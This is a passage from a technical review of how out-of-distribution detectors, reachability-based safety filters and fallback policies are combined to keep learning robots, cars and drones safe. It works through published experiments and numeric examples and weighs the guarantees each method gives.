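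Sinha and colleagues use a delivery drone as an example. At high speed, missing an obstacle in a single image can make a collision unavoidable. But failing to recognise an unfamiliar bird far away matters much less than missing a nearby tree, so a monitor has to account for how an error would affect the flight.

They also warn that errors on the same trip are correlated. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 5% of images. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the same obstacle three times in a row would be 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But a drone usually encounters only one kind of weather and light on a flight, and a network trained on daytime images may miss the obstacle in every image at night.

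### A failure nobody listed

V measures the margin to the failures the designer listed. If the designer listed only the wall, the car can hit a cyclist while V is 20 metres.

The operator would see harm occur while V is positive. After every accident or near miss, engineers can therefore check what V was shortly beforehand. If it was positive, and the residuals and sensors were in order, the failure set is probably incomplete. This check finds the gap only after something has gone wrong, either in operation or in simulation. Before deployment, people who did not write the failure set can search for hazards it leaves out.

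Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) note in *Can you trust your Agent?* that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers "unknown unknowns", conditions that nobody considered at design time but that can lead to harm. They find the standard vague about how to uncover these conditions. An out-of-distribution detector can't fill this gap by itself. If cyclists appear in most of the training recordings, for example, a cyclist will not normally trigger an alarm.

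### A fallback that does not work

The car's recoverable set is correct only if the brakes respond at once and at full strength. If they respond 0.2 seconds late and the car coasts in the meantime, it needs about 10 metres instead of 8 to stop from 8 m/s.

The operator would see the filter command full braking while the car hardly slows. The residual would look the same on a steep downhill road. Engineers need to know the cause to repair the car, but the guarantee fails in both cases.

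They can test the brakes regularly at low speed in an open space. To show with 95% confidence that the brakes fail in fewer than one use in 1,000, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble emergencies, because brakes that work when cold may fade when hot.

Human fallbacks are harder to test. In earlier experiments with learning helicopters, a trained pilot could take over at any time, but Fisac and colleagues point out that handing control to a pilot is notoriously likely to cause accidents. A fallback can also create a new danger. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that lands when its vision becomes unreliable, which could bring it down on a busy road.

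### A start outside the recoverable set

Suppose someone switches on the system when the car is already moving at 8 m/s, 7 metres from the wall. V is −1 metre. The filter brakes immediately, but the car may still hit the wall at 2.8 m/s.

The easiest assumption to test is that the system starts in a safe state. A negative V at the first reading tells the operator that it doesn't, and the designer can prevent the system from taking control until V is positive. But this check uses the same disturbance bound, state estimate and failure set as the filter, so an error in any of them can make an unsafe start look safe.

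The same check is needed whenever control passes to a different fallback. If an alarm switches the car to an emergency controller that can't use the camera, the car's state at that moment must be in that controller's own recoverable set.

### Why detection and fallback developed apart

A detector could warn that some of these assumptions no longer hold, so combining it with a fallback seems an obvious step. Yet eight years after Amodei and colleagues wrote that the two had not been combined, Haider and colleagues still described work on detection and work on safety as relatively isolated. To their knowledge, nobody had studied how out-of-distribution detection affects the safety of reinforcement learning systems. Fisac and colleagues had, however, already partly connected the two areas by adding an online check to a reachability filter, though for a flight model with only two state variables.

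According to Haider and colleagues, researchers tested whether detectors detected changes in the environment, but not whether they prevented accidents. Researchers working on safe reinforcement learning mostly tested their agents in the same environment they had trained them in, where a detector would have had little to detect.

Sinha and colleagues add that machine learning research usually evaluates one model on independent inputs, whereas a robot's decisions affect what it encounters next. There was also no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data. Control engineers had developed filters for learned policies, but these were for systems with known dynamics and state. In 2022, Sinha and colleagues called the problem of certifiably connecting monitors and fallbacks in complex systems "broadly understudied".

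The methods themselves suggest further reasons, although these are inferences rather than explanations that the researchers gave for the separation:

- *Different inputs.* A detector typically scores an image or another raw input, while reachability analysis starts from a state such as a distance and a speed. A score of 0.93 for a strange image has no place in the formula d − v²/8.
- *No action.* An unfamiliar image may show an obstacle or a harmless new billboard. The score alone doesn't tell the robot whether to brake, swerve or carry on.
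- *Error rates.* A worst-case proof covers every disturbance within the bound. If a detector misses one unfamiliar situation in 20, the proof no longer covers every case. A probabilistic proof could allow for misses, but the designer would have to know how often they occur in situations that nobody has anticipated.
- *Shared faults.* If a dirty camera misleads the agent's policy, it may mislead the fallback as well. Sinha and colleagues do say that fallbacks may need redundant or alternative sources of information, which makes the problem much larger than measuring one model's uncertainty.

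Musau and colleagues designed a safety switch that can work without such a detector. According to the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), it computes in real time which states a reinforcement learning controller could reach in the near future, and hands over to a safety controller if any are unsafe. The switch detects danger that its model can predict, but would not necessarily detect that the model had become inaccurate.

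### What a combination needs

The alarm has to come while the fallback can still prevent the failure. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot policies that take images and written instructions as input, therefore evaluates each monitor together with the intervention it triggers. It treats recoverability as depending on the available recovery actions and the time left, as well as the robot's state.

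Suppose the car is moving at 8 m/s and the camera network wrongly reports an empty road. The filter lets the agent accelerate at 3 m/s², and the disturbance adds another 1 m/s². If the alarm comes after 0.3 seconds, the car has travelled 2.58 metres and reached 9.2 m/s. It then needs another 9.2²/8, or 10.58 metres, to stop, for a total of 13.2 metres, compared with 8 if it had braked immediately.

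For any speed v and delay T, the distance is v²/8 + 2vT + 4T².

| Delay | Distance needed from 8 m/s |
|---|---|
| none | 8.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 9.6 m |
| 0.3 s | 13.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 17.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 28.0 m |

A designer who knows the longest possible delay can keep the extra distance in reserve by raising the filter's threshold for V to 2vT + 4T². This protects the car if the camera freezes, because the last reliable reading still included the reserve. Even with this reserve, the filter can't keep the car away from an obstacle that the camera network never registered, so the detector has to react to the unfamiliar image while the obstacle is still far enough away.

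The fallback also has to work without the component that failed. In the earlier example of a narrow obstacle on a wide road, a car moving at 20 m/s needs 14 metres to swerve around the obstacle or 25 metres to stop. The car has to know where the obstacle is to swerve around it, but not to brake in a straight line. If the fallback has to work when the camera fails, the filter must keep 25 metres clear at all times, even though 14 would be enough with a working camera.

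Finally, false alarms have to be rare. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tested a failure detector on 2,772 recorded attempts by a robot policy, of which 135 failed. At the threshold used in operation, the detector flagged 80% of the failures (108) and 2.0% of the successful attempts (about 53). A lower threshold caught 96% of the failures but also flagged 6.1% of the successful attempts, so about 161 of its 291 alarms were false.

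The proportion of false alarms rises as failures become rarer. If only one attempt in 1,000 failed, the stricter setting would produce about 25 false alarms for each correct one. Stopping at every alarm could still be worthwhile. If an accident is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, stopping makes sense whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%, and after one of these alarms it is nearly 4%. However, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can train operators to ignore alerts.

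A robot can also trigger fewer alarms by staying in familiar conditions. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data, which would simplify the monitor's task and reduce how often the fallback is needed. Another option is to monitor danger as well as unfamiliarity. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking robot to a balancing policy if it predicts that the robot can't recover or the prediction is very uncertain. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes.

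### Types of detector

Most detectors use one or more of four signals:

| Type | What raises the alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | A network that learned to compress and restore normal inputs restores this one badly | An unfamiliar input that is easy to restore, such as a blank image |
| Density | The input lies where there were few training data | Black ice that looks like damp asphalt |
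| Ensemble | Several networks trained on the same data disagree | A case in which they all make the same mistake |
| Transition test | The next state differs from the predicted one | An unusually heavy box that the robot hasn't lifted yet |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a density detector for agents playing Atari video games. For each state s, they take the list of numbers f(s) in the policy network's last layer before its output. They group these lists by the action the policy chose and calculate the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of each group c. The score is

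M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

The detector's score is the squared distance from a state to the nearest group, measured relative to that group's usual spread. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in the first adds 25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 0.25. If the features are normally distributed, at most 1% of ordinary states score above 9.2, so a detector with that threshold can flag the first deviation and ignore the second.

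A few corrupted recordings can inflate the spread and hide real outliers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a version that calculates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the data. This version performed at least as well as the ordinary one when some observations were corrupted. Their test cases included random noise, deliberately misleading changes to the image, and pictures from other games. Pictures from other games are much easier to recognise as unusual than a slightly icier road.

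Transition tests are closest to the residual check on the car's disturbance bound, because they compare what happened with what the model predicted. A more elaborate test isn't necessarily better. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* tested whether comparing a transition's forward and backward likelihoods improves detection, and found no added benefit. A version that used only the forward likelihood scored better on one accuracy measure and raised alarms sooner.

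### Whether detectors make a learning agent safer

Haider and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a box and move it to a target. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts under normal conditions. They then changed the task in five ways, ran 100 attempts with each change, and counted an accident whenever the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

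None of the normal attempts ended in an accident. With the changes, the number of accidents ranged from 12, when the box started near the edge of the table, to 68, when it kept moving sideways.

The three detectors learned from 100 normal attempts. One measured the distance to the nearest recorded state, one predicted a sequence of states with a recurrent network, and one, called PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action. All three did well by the usual measure, *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen step from a changed task receives a higher score than a normal step. Their average AUROC was about 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

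But an alarm that comes after the box has fallen still improves a detector's score on this measure. When the robot handled a sphere instead of a box, all three detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.97, yet two of them often raised the alarm only after the accident.

Haider and colleagues therefore determined the last moment at which an alarm would have helped. They replayed every attempt that ended in an accident, but switched from the policy to a fallback that stopped moving the arm. They made the switch one step before the accident, then two steps before, and so on, until the accident no longer happened. In reachability terms, they searched for the point at which each attempt left the fallback's recoverable set.

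| Change | Accidents | Preventable by stopping the arm | Average steps of warning needed | Accidents PEDM detected in time | PEDM's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 75% | 52% |
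| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 29% | 100% |

PEDM had the best results on average, but it detected only 65% of accidents in time and had a false-alarm rate of 81%. The other two detected 52% and 55% in time, with more false alarms. PEDM did no better than chance, because an alarm that went off at the start of a randomly chosen 81% of attempts would have caught about 81% of the preventable accidents in time.

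In most of these false alarms, the detector had correctly detected a change in the box, but the robot could often cope with it. Haider and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection is very sensitive but not very specific, and doesn't distinguish dangerous unfamiliar situations from harmless ones.

The fallback, stopping the arm, was also a limitation. It could have prevented almost every accident with the large or heavy box, but only 27 of the 68 with the moving box. With this fallback, even a perfect detector could not have prevented the other 41.

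Which detector worked best also depended on what had changed. The one that compared single states warned in time of 92% of the accidents near the edge of the table, but only 10% of those with the heavy box, which looked like any other box until the robot lifted it. These results come from one simulated task with one rule for setting thresholds, so the percentages may not apply to other robots, but they do show that a high AUROC is poor evidence of safety.

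### Can detection be guaranteed?

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a guarantee for detection itself. They distinguish two situations. In the first, the agent reaches a state that it rarely encountered in training or where outcomes are highly uncertain. In the second, the environment responds differently than it did in training, for example because gravity is stronger.

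The detector uses an ensemble of five networks, each trained to reconstruct the next state from the present one. Its threshold is the δ-quantile of the reconstruction errors recorded in the training environment, for a chosen δ. The alarm goes off if all five networks' errors on a new transition reach or exceed the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees that the detector catches at least a fraction 1 − δ of out-of-distribution cases.

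With δ at 0.05, however, only 5% of ordinary errors are below the threshold, so a single network would flag 95% of *ordinary* transitions. It would also flag at least 95% of unfamiliar ones if their errors tend to be at least as large as ordinary ones. A detector that ignored its input and raised the alarm at random 95% of the time would also flag 95% of both kinds.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate leads to many false positives, which they reduce by requiring five networks to agree before flagging a transition. If the networks' errors were independent, the detector would still flag 0.95⁵, or 77%, of ordinary transitions. Requiring agreement also weakens the guarantee, because if each network can miss 5% of unfamiliar cases, the detector can miss up to 25%.

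The underlying problem is that all the calibration data come from the training environment, so they show how large the prediction errors are only in familiar conditions. A car coasting across a frozen lake might move more smoothly than on asphalt, which could make the errors smaller. The detector could then raise no alarm until the car tried to brake.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a detector that checks whether a robot's behaviour is consistent over time. The detector uses conformal prediction to limit false alarms in familiar conditions. It isn't guaranteed to catch failures, because that would require either examples of failures or assumptions about unfamiliar situations. Even the limit on false alarms holds only on average over many possible calibration datasets.

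Prashant and colleagues tested their detector on four standard simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes of each. Half used the original environment, a quarter had random changes to the agent's actions, and a quarter had altered physical parameters such as gravity or mass. The overall area under the curve, a measure like AUROC, was between 0.76 and 0.88. In every task, this was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than for any of the four comparison detectors, although some of those did better on particular kinds of change. The results support the claim that the detector can rank situations by unfamiliarity, but they don't test the guarantee, because the measure covers all possible thresholds rather than the detection rate at a chosen δ.

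The detector was more accurate when it compared states two steps apart instead of one, but it took longer to raise the alarm. For a car moving at 8 m/s that checks its state every 0.1 seconds, the extra step adds at least 0.8 metres to the distance it needs.

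## Systems that join a detector to a fallback policy

The detectors that Haider and colleagues tested often raised the alarm too late for the fallback to help. Three systems connect the detector to the reachability computation. The system by Fisac and colleagues measures how far a flying robot departs from its model and moves the robot to safer states when the model seems unreliable. The system in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) ensures at every step that the robot has a plan that works without its camera. UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, counts unfamiliar situations as failures, so the fallback steers away from them in advance.

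### A disturbance bound learned in flight

Fisac and colleagues treat the disturbance as an unknown function of the state. The residual between measured and predicted motion gives a noisy sample of this function wherever the robot has been. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that infers a whole function from scattered samples, estimates the rest. It gives a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state s, and σ is large where there are no measurements nearby. For a single disturbance, the bound is

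D(s) = [ μ(s) − zσ(s), μ(s) + zσ(s) ]

where z sets the probability p that the interval contains the true disturbance. For p = 95%, z is 1.96. If the braking car's disturbance has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.51 m/s², the bound is the familiar ±1 m/s². The computer then uses this bound to calculate the safety value V.

The 95% applies to each state separately. If the disturbances at 25 states were independent, the probability that the bound holds at all of them would be only 0.95²⁵, or 28%. Disturbances at neighbouring states are usually similar, so the actual probability is higher, but it can still be well below 95%.

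Recalculating V can take seconds or minutes, while new measurements arrive constantly. Between recalculations, the system therefore tests the old bound against the new data by computing

λ(s) = Pr( the disturbance at s lies in D(s), given all measurements so far )

Immediately after a recalculation, λ equals p. Suppose the car's brakes then turn out weaker than expected, and the new measurements move the mean disturbance to 0.8 m/s² without changing the standard deviation. The probability that the disturbance is within ±1 m/s² falls to about 65%. If the designer set the threshold λ₀ at 80%, the safest policy takes control, even though V is still positive. The agent gets control back once λ is above the threshold again and V is positive.

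With p close to 1, the bound can be so wide that the safe set is empty. With a smaller p, later measurements are more likely to reduce confidence in the bound. If λ₀ is close to p, small deviations trigger the fallback.

### Why one correct level is enough

When the safest policy takes over, it keeps V from falling at that moment with probability at least λ. The test of λ covers only the present state, so it doesn't guarantee anything about later states.

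Fisac and colleagues derive a lasting guarantee from the *level sets* of V, each of which contains all the states where V has a particular value α. The boundary of the safe set is one of these, and a disturbance bound that is correct there is enough to keep the system inside. They prove that if the bound is correct throughout a level set with α above zero, the safest policy can likewise keep V from ever falling below α, because the system would have to cross that level set first. If the bound is wrong at higher values of V, the system may lose some of its safety margin, but V won't fall below α. Errors at lower values don't matter because the system never reaches those states.

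Suppose ice covers the last 3 metres before the wall and reduces the car's worst-case deceleration from 4 to 1 m/s². The designer doesn't know this and uses V = d − v²/8. At 8 m/s, a filter that waits until V is zero starts braking 8 metres from the wall. The car reaches the ice after 5 metres and hits the wall at about 4.2 m/s. Every state with V = 4 is at least 4 metres from the wall, where the 4 m/s² bound is correct. If the safest policy takes over at V = 4, the car starts braking 12 metres from the wall and stops before the ice, at least 4 metres short of the wall.

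The system doesn't know which levels are reliable, so it would have to estimate the probability that at least one level between zero and its present V is correct throughout:

γ(s) = Pr( for some α between 0 and V(s), the bound is correct at every state where V = α )

If slow drives close to the wall have already revealed the ice, γ falls as the car approaches, because the levels still below the car cross the ice. The safest policy takes over when γ drops to a threshold, when a reliable level probably still lies between the car and the ice.

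This test is hard to compute. Fisac and colleagues cite numerical methods that could evaluate the joint probability for only about 25 points, far too few to cover many levels. They suggest a lower bound that uses all 25 points on one level at a time and takes the most reliable level. Even this is demanding for a robot's onboard computer, so their flights used only the local test of λ.

### The quadrotor and the fan

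The experiments used quadrotors learning to fly up and down along a set path. The model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and the failure set consisted of the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

In one flight, which did not use the detector, the agent started in mid-air with every weight in its policy at zero, so it first let the quadrotor fall. The filter, set for a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s², applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the agent could climb, and after 60 it roughly followed the path. The overrides prevented a crash but slowed learning, because the algorithm learned from the effects of its own actions, which the filter kept replacing.

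Another flight tested the detector's response to a poor model. After 10 seconds, the system replaced its cautious initial bound with one calculated from the few measurements it had. The new bound was too narrow, so the new safe set was too large. As the quadrotor descended, the measured disturbances approached the edge of the bound, λ fell, and the safest policy repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the ground. A bound based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and low confidence in the model caused no further overrides. The quadrotor had left the initial safe set during the flight, but it stayed inside the final one throughout.

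The final experiment introduced a disturbance that the model did not cover. About 45 seconds into the flight, a fan on the ground started blowing at the quadrotor, and its effect was stronger closer to the floor. The designers had allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s², which was more than enough without the fan. With the test of λ, the quadrotor retreated from the affected region and stayed out of it, whereas without the test it hit the ground several times.

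The detector made a difference in this setting, but the comparison consists of only one flight with the test and one without. The fan was also a fairly easy case, because its effect grew gradually as the quadrotor descended, which gave it some warning. The theory assumes that the disturbance changes gradually from state to state, but the car would have no such warning of ice with a sharp edge unless it had driven there before.

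The paper consolidates earlier work by the same group, including *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014) by Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues. That work combined reachability analysis with a model that estimates its own uncertainty, two years before Amodei and colleagues described the combination as missing. But a Gaussian process over two state variables is much simpler than a detector for camera images.

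*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. It bounds the disturbance by a chosen multiple of the standard deviation among the networks' predictions, and this bound can depend on the action as well as the state. If the strength of the car's brakes is uncertain by 10%, full braking at 5 m/s² may be off by 0.5 m/s², while coasting is unaffected. A bound that ignored the action would have to allow for 0.5 m/s² in both cases. The resulting safe set is valid only if the bound contains the real model error, which it may not if all the networks make the same mistake.

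### A plan that works without the camera

Fisac and colleagues' method assumes that the robot knows its state. A robot that uses a neural network to estimate its state from camera images may not know it when an image is unlike those the network was trained on.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone assume that the robot has two sources of information. One is a neural network that estimates the full state from camera images but may fail without warning. The other is a set of sensors, such as a speedometer, that always work but don't provide enough information for the robot to do its job.

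The robot's safe region, called a *recovery set*, must also meet the condition that a policy using only the reliable sensors keeps the robot there. A drone that has landed in a field meets this condition because it doesn't need to detect obstacles while its motors are off. A drone hovering between buildings may not, because wind can push it towards a wall that it can no longer detect.

The robot uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. At every step it makes two plans, one for its task and one for reaching the recovery set. The recovery plan has to work for every disturbance within the bound and every perception error up to a limit chosen by the designer. Each step then works as follows:

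1. The robot estimates its state from the camera, and a detector gives the image an anomaly score.
2. If the score does not trigger an alarm, the robot computes both plans, which must begin with the same action, and carries out that action.
3. If there is an alarm, the robot continues with the recovery plan from the previous step, using only the reliable sensors.
4. Once it has completed the plan, the recovery policy keeps it in the recovery set.

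The two plans share their first action, so the robot has already completed the first step of its recovery plan when the detector raises an alarm. It doesn't need the suspect image because it made that plan from the previous image.

For example, suppose the camera measures the wall as 10 metres away, with an error of at most 0.5 metres, and the car is moving at 8 m/s. Both plans begin by coasting for 0.1 seconds. Under the worst disturbance, the car travels 0.8 metres in that time and speeds up to 8.1 m/s, then needs 8.2 metres to stop. It therefore stops within 9 metres, which is enough even if the wall is only 9.5 metres away. If the next image triggers an alarm, the car can brake to a halt without knowing where the wall is.

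A larger error limit makes the robot more cautious in normal operation, while a smaller one makes it abandon its task more often. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot always satisfies its constraints if it starts with a valid pair of plans and the alarm comes no later than the first *perception fault*, an error above the limit.

Earlier systems also switched to a fallback when an image looked unfamiliar. Richter and Roy's system, described in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017), detected unfamiliar images by how badly an autoencoder reconstructed them. According to Sinha and colleagues, these systems relied on fallbacks that were specific to one application or that the designers assumed to be safe. They add that Richter and Roy also assumed the learned model worked perfectly in familiar conditions.

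### Calibrating the alarm on real faults

The proof requires the alarm to be raised in time, which an anomaly score alone can't guarantee. Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the score threshold that triggers the alarm. Unlike most detectors, theirs bases this threshold on examples of failure.

The designer records runs for which the true state is available and, in each run with a perception fault, notes the anomaly score at the first fault. Scores within a run are correlated, but the runs are independent, so the designer can apply ordinary conformal prediction by taking one score from each.

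Suppose there are 49 such scores, all different, and the designer chooses a miss rate δ of 10%. The rule then raises the alarm whenever a new score is higher than at least five of these 49. If the next fault comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the ranking. The rule misses the fault only if that score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/50, or 10%.

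If A is the number of recorded faults, the end-to-end theorem guarantees

Pr( the robot stays safe until the time limit ) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(A + 1) − TV

The guarantee depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between the distributions of conditions at the first fault in the recorded runs and in deployment. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With 49 faults and δ at 10%, the guarantee is 88% if TV is zero and 58% if TV is 0.3. If faults in deployment are very different from those in the recordings, TV can be close to 1, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

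Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that TV can't be tightly bounded without further assumptions. They prove that it is zero if the mix of environments is the same in calibration and deployment, and if the designer collects the recordings with the same controller, using the true state to trigger the fallback at the first fault. The robot is then also safe during data collection.

The guarantee can therefore cover conditions absent from the camera network's training data, but only if the calibration runs included them. For example, it can cover rain even if the network was trained only in sunshine. The designer doesn't have to retrain the network, but needs at least ten recorded faults to limit the total risk to 10%, and at least 100 to limit it to 1%. With fewer, the method can meet the limit only by always raising the alarm.

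### Landing beside a road and taxiing in the rain

Two quadrotor simulations tested the planning method with a perfect alarm. In the first, the quadrotor's vision failed while it was using a camera to land. Its recovery plan was to climb away, which required knowing only its orientation and velocity. A controller designed as if the camera would always work crashed the quadrotor into the ground.

In the second simulation, the quadrotor had to cross a road on which it must never land. Its recovery set was the ground on either side. It approached with a plan to land on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only after finding a plan to land on the far side. Under another controller, which looked for a recovery plan only after the camera had failed, the quadrotor had to land on the road. A fallback may therefore have to change how the robot behaves long before any alarm.

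Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in a realistic flight simulator, with an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of that line. In 20 runs without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

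The fallback was to brake to a stop. The alarm used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, as in Richter and Roy's work. An error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position counted as a perception fault. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs in varying weather and tested it on 900 more. The rate of missed faults stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting, and the alarm produced almost no false alarms for risk limits as low as 5%.

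With the total risk limited to 10%, the aircraft never left the permitted part of the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. The remaining stops were unnecessary for safety, but not all were false alarms, because a perception fault doesn't always lead to an accident.

The calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather, which closely matched the theorem's assumptions, so the results don't show what would happen in kinds of weather missing from the calibration runs. The method also doesn't yet allow the robot to resume its task after an alarm, so every false alarm ends the run.

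### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

Seo and colleagues show that the world model inside a latent safety filter can make a dangerous action look safe. Their simulated car had to avoid a region that it had never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into this region, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place outside it. A filter relying on this prediction would have let the car enter the region.

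The predicted state after the jump looked familiar, so a detector that checked only predicted states would have missed the error. UNISafe instead checks each *transition*, the combination of a latent state z and an action a. Its detector measures how strongly several networks disagree in their predictions of the next latent state.

Disagreement can also result from noise, so each network predicts a standard deviation as well as a mean. The uncertainty score is

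u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term measures total uncertainty, and the second measures the noise that the networks expect. What remains is epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks predict a car's speed after braking as 4 and 8 m/s. If each gives a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the predictions hardly overlap, and the score is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two such networks. If each gives a standard deviation of 4 m/s, the score is only 0.12, because both speeds are quite likely under either prediction. A detector that used only the difference between the two means would score both cases the same.

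UNISafe then includes the score in the safety margin:

margin = min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here l(z) is the margin to known failures, ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty, and κ is a positive scaling factor. If l(z) is 0.6, ε is 1, the uncertainty u is 1.4 and κ is 1, the combined margin is −0.4, so the situation counts as a failure even though no known failure is near.

Reachability analysis uses this margin like any other, so V is negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid both known failures and unfamiliar transitions. For example, if a car's model has no data on driving over a frozen lake, an ordinary detector may not raise the alarm until the car is on the ice. A filter that treats the ice as a failure brakes early enough to stop at the shore.

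UNISafe's filter also checks the fallback's action, and if that action is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for human help. In the Jenga experiment, the robot continued when a block had an unfamiliar colour that the model could handle, but halted when the images differed greatly from the training data.

### What the calibration of UNISafe guarantees

Seo and colleagues also use conformal prediction to set the threshold ε, but they calibrate it only on familiar recordings. In one task, they computed the 95th percentile of the transitions' uncertainty in each of 100 recordings, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these values. A new recording from the same conditions then has at least a 95% chance of having at least 95% of its transitions below ε.

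This limits false alarms, whereas Sinha and colleagues' calibration limits missed faults. UNISafe needs no examples of unfamiliar situations, but because its calibration data are all familiar, its guarantee covers only how often the detector flags familiar transitions, not how many unfamiliar ones it detects. Seo and colleagues state that this guarantee applies only to the detector, not to the whole filter. The world model can also be wrong about familiar transitions.

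In the simulated car, the filter's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold ε. With the calibrated value, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe states, even though no training run had entered the forbidden region. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced the figure for safe states to 85%.

A related experiment tested when a detector is worth having. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data contained 1,000 safe drives plus a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states classed correctly, depended on the number of random drives:

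| Random drives | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

The detector made up for missing examples of failure, but added nothing once there were plenty.

### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. All but one of the filters learned from recordings of 3,000 attempts, both safe and unsafe. The other learned from only 1,500 successful attempts. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

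| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy. The variant that uses total uncertainty, which does not separate noise from lack of data, failed slightly less often, but with 1,000 starts, chance could explain a difference of 2 percentage points. That variant also left far more attempts unfinished, which supports measuring epistemic uncertainty (the part due to lack of data) separately.

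The filter trained only on successes treats every failure as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues included it to represent earlier methods that keep a system close to its data, such as *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang and colleagues, 2022) and *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda and colleagues, 2023). They object that these methods either count only safe trajectories as familiar or don't calibrate their detectors. The filter's 28% failure rate suggests that learning from successes alone discards useful information, although the filter is only a stand-in for the earlier methods.

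UNISafe also helped a policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, reducing its failure rate from 44% to 15%, although 28% of attempts remained unfinished. The ordinary latent filter raised the failure rate to 51%. When the blocks also varied in size, weight and friction, UNISafe reduced the imitation policy's failure rate from 58% to 31%.

In the Jenga experiment, a real robot arm had to pull a block from a tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. The UNISafe filter let a person steering the arm tilt and move blocks carefully, but intervened when an action became erratic or unfamiliar.

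Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. They had even given the latent filter a stricter safety threshold, because it overestimated how safe unfamiliar actions were.

This is the strongest hardware result for UNISafe, but every replay used actions that had already brought the tower down, so it doesn't measure how often the filter would interfere with good play. The blocks also always started in nearly the same arrangement. The researchers say the model can't reliably keep a completely different tower from falling, although it can detect that the arrangement is unfamiliar.

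### Unfamiliarity as a penalty on reward

These three systems combine detection with reachability analysis. In robust policy improvement, a measure of unfamiliarity can affect which policy the designer trains. SPIBB measures unfamiliarity by counting recorded examples. For camera images, disagreement among networks can replace the count.

Seo and colleagues tested such a measure with LOMPO, a method that learns a policy from recordings and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its reward. At each step, the block-plucking agent received

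reward − 0.5u

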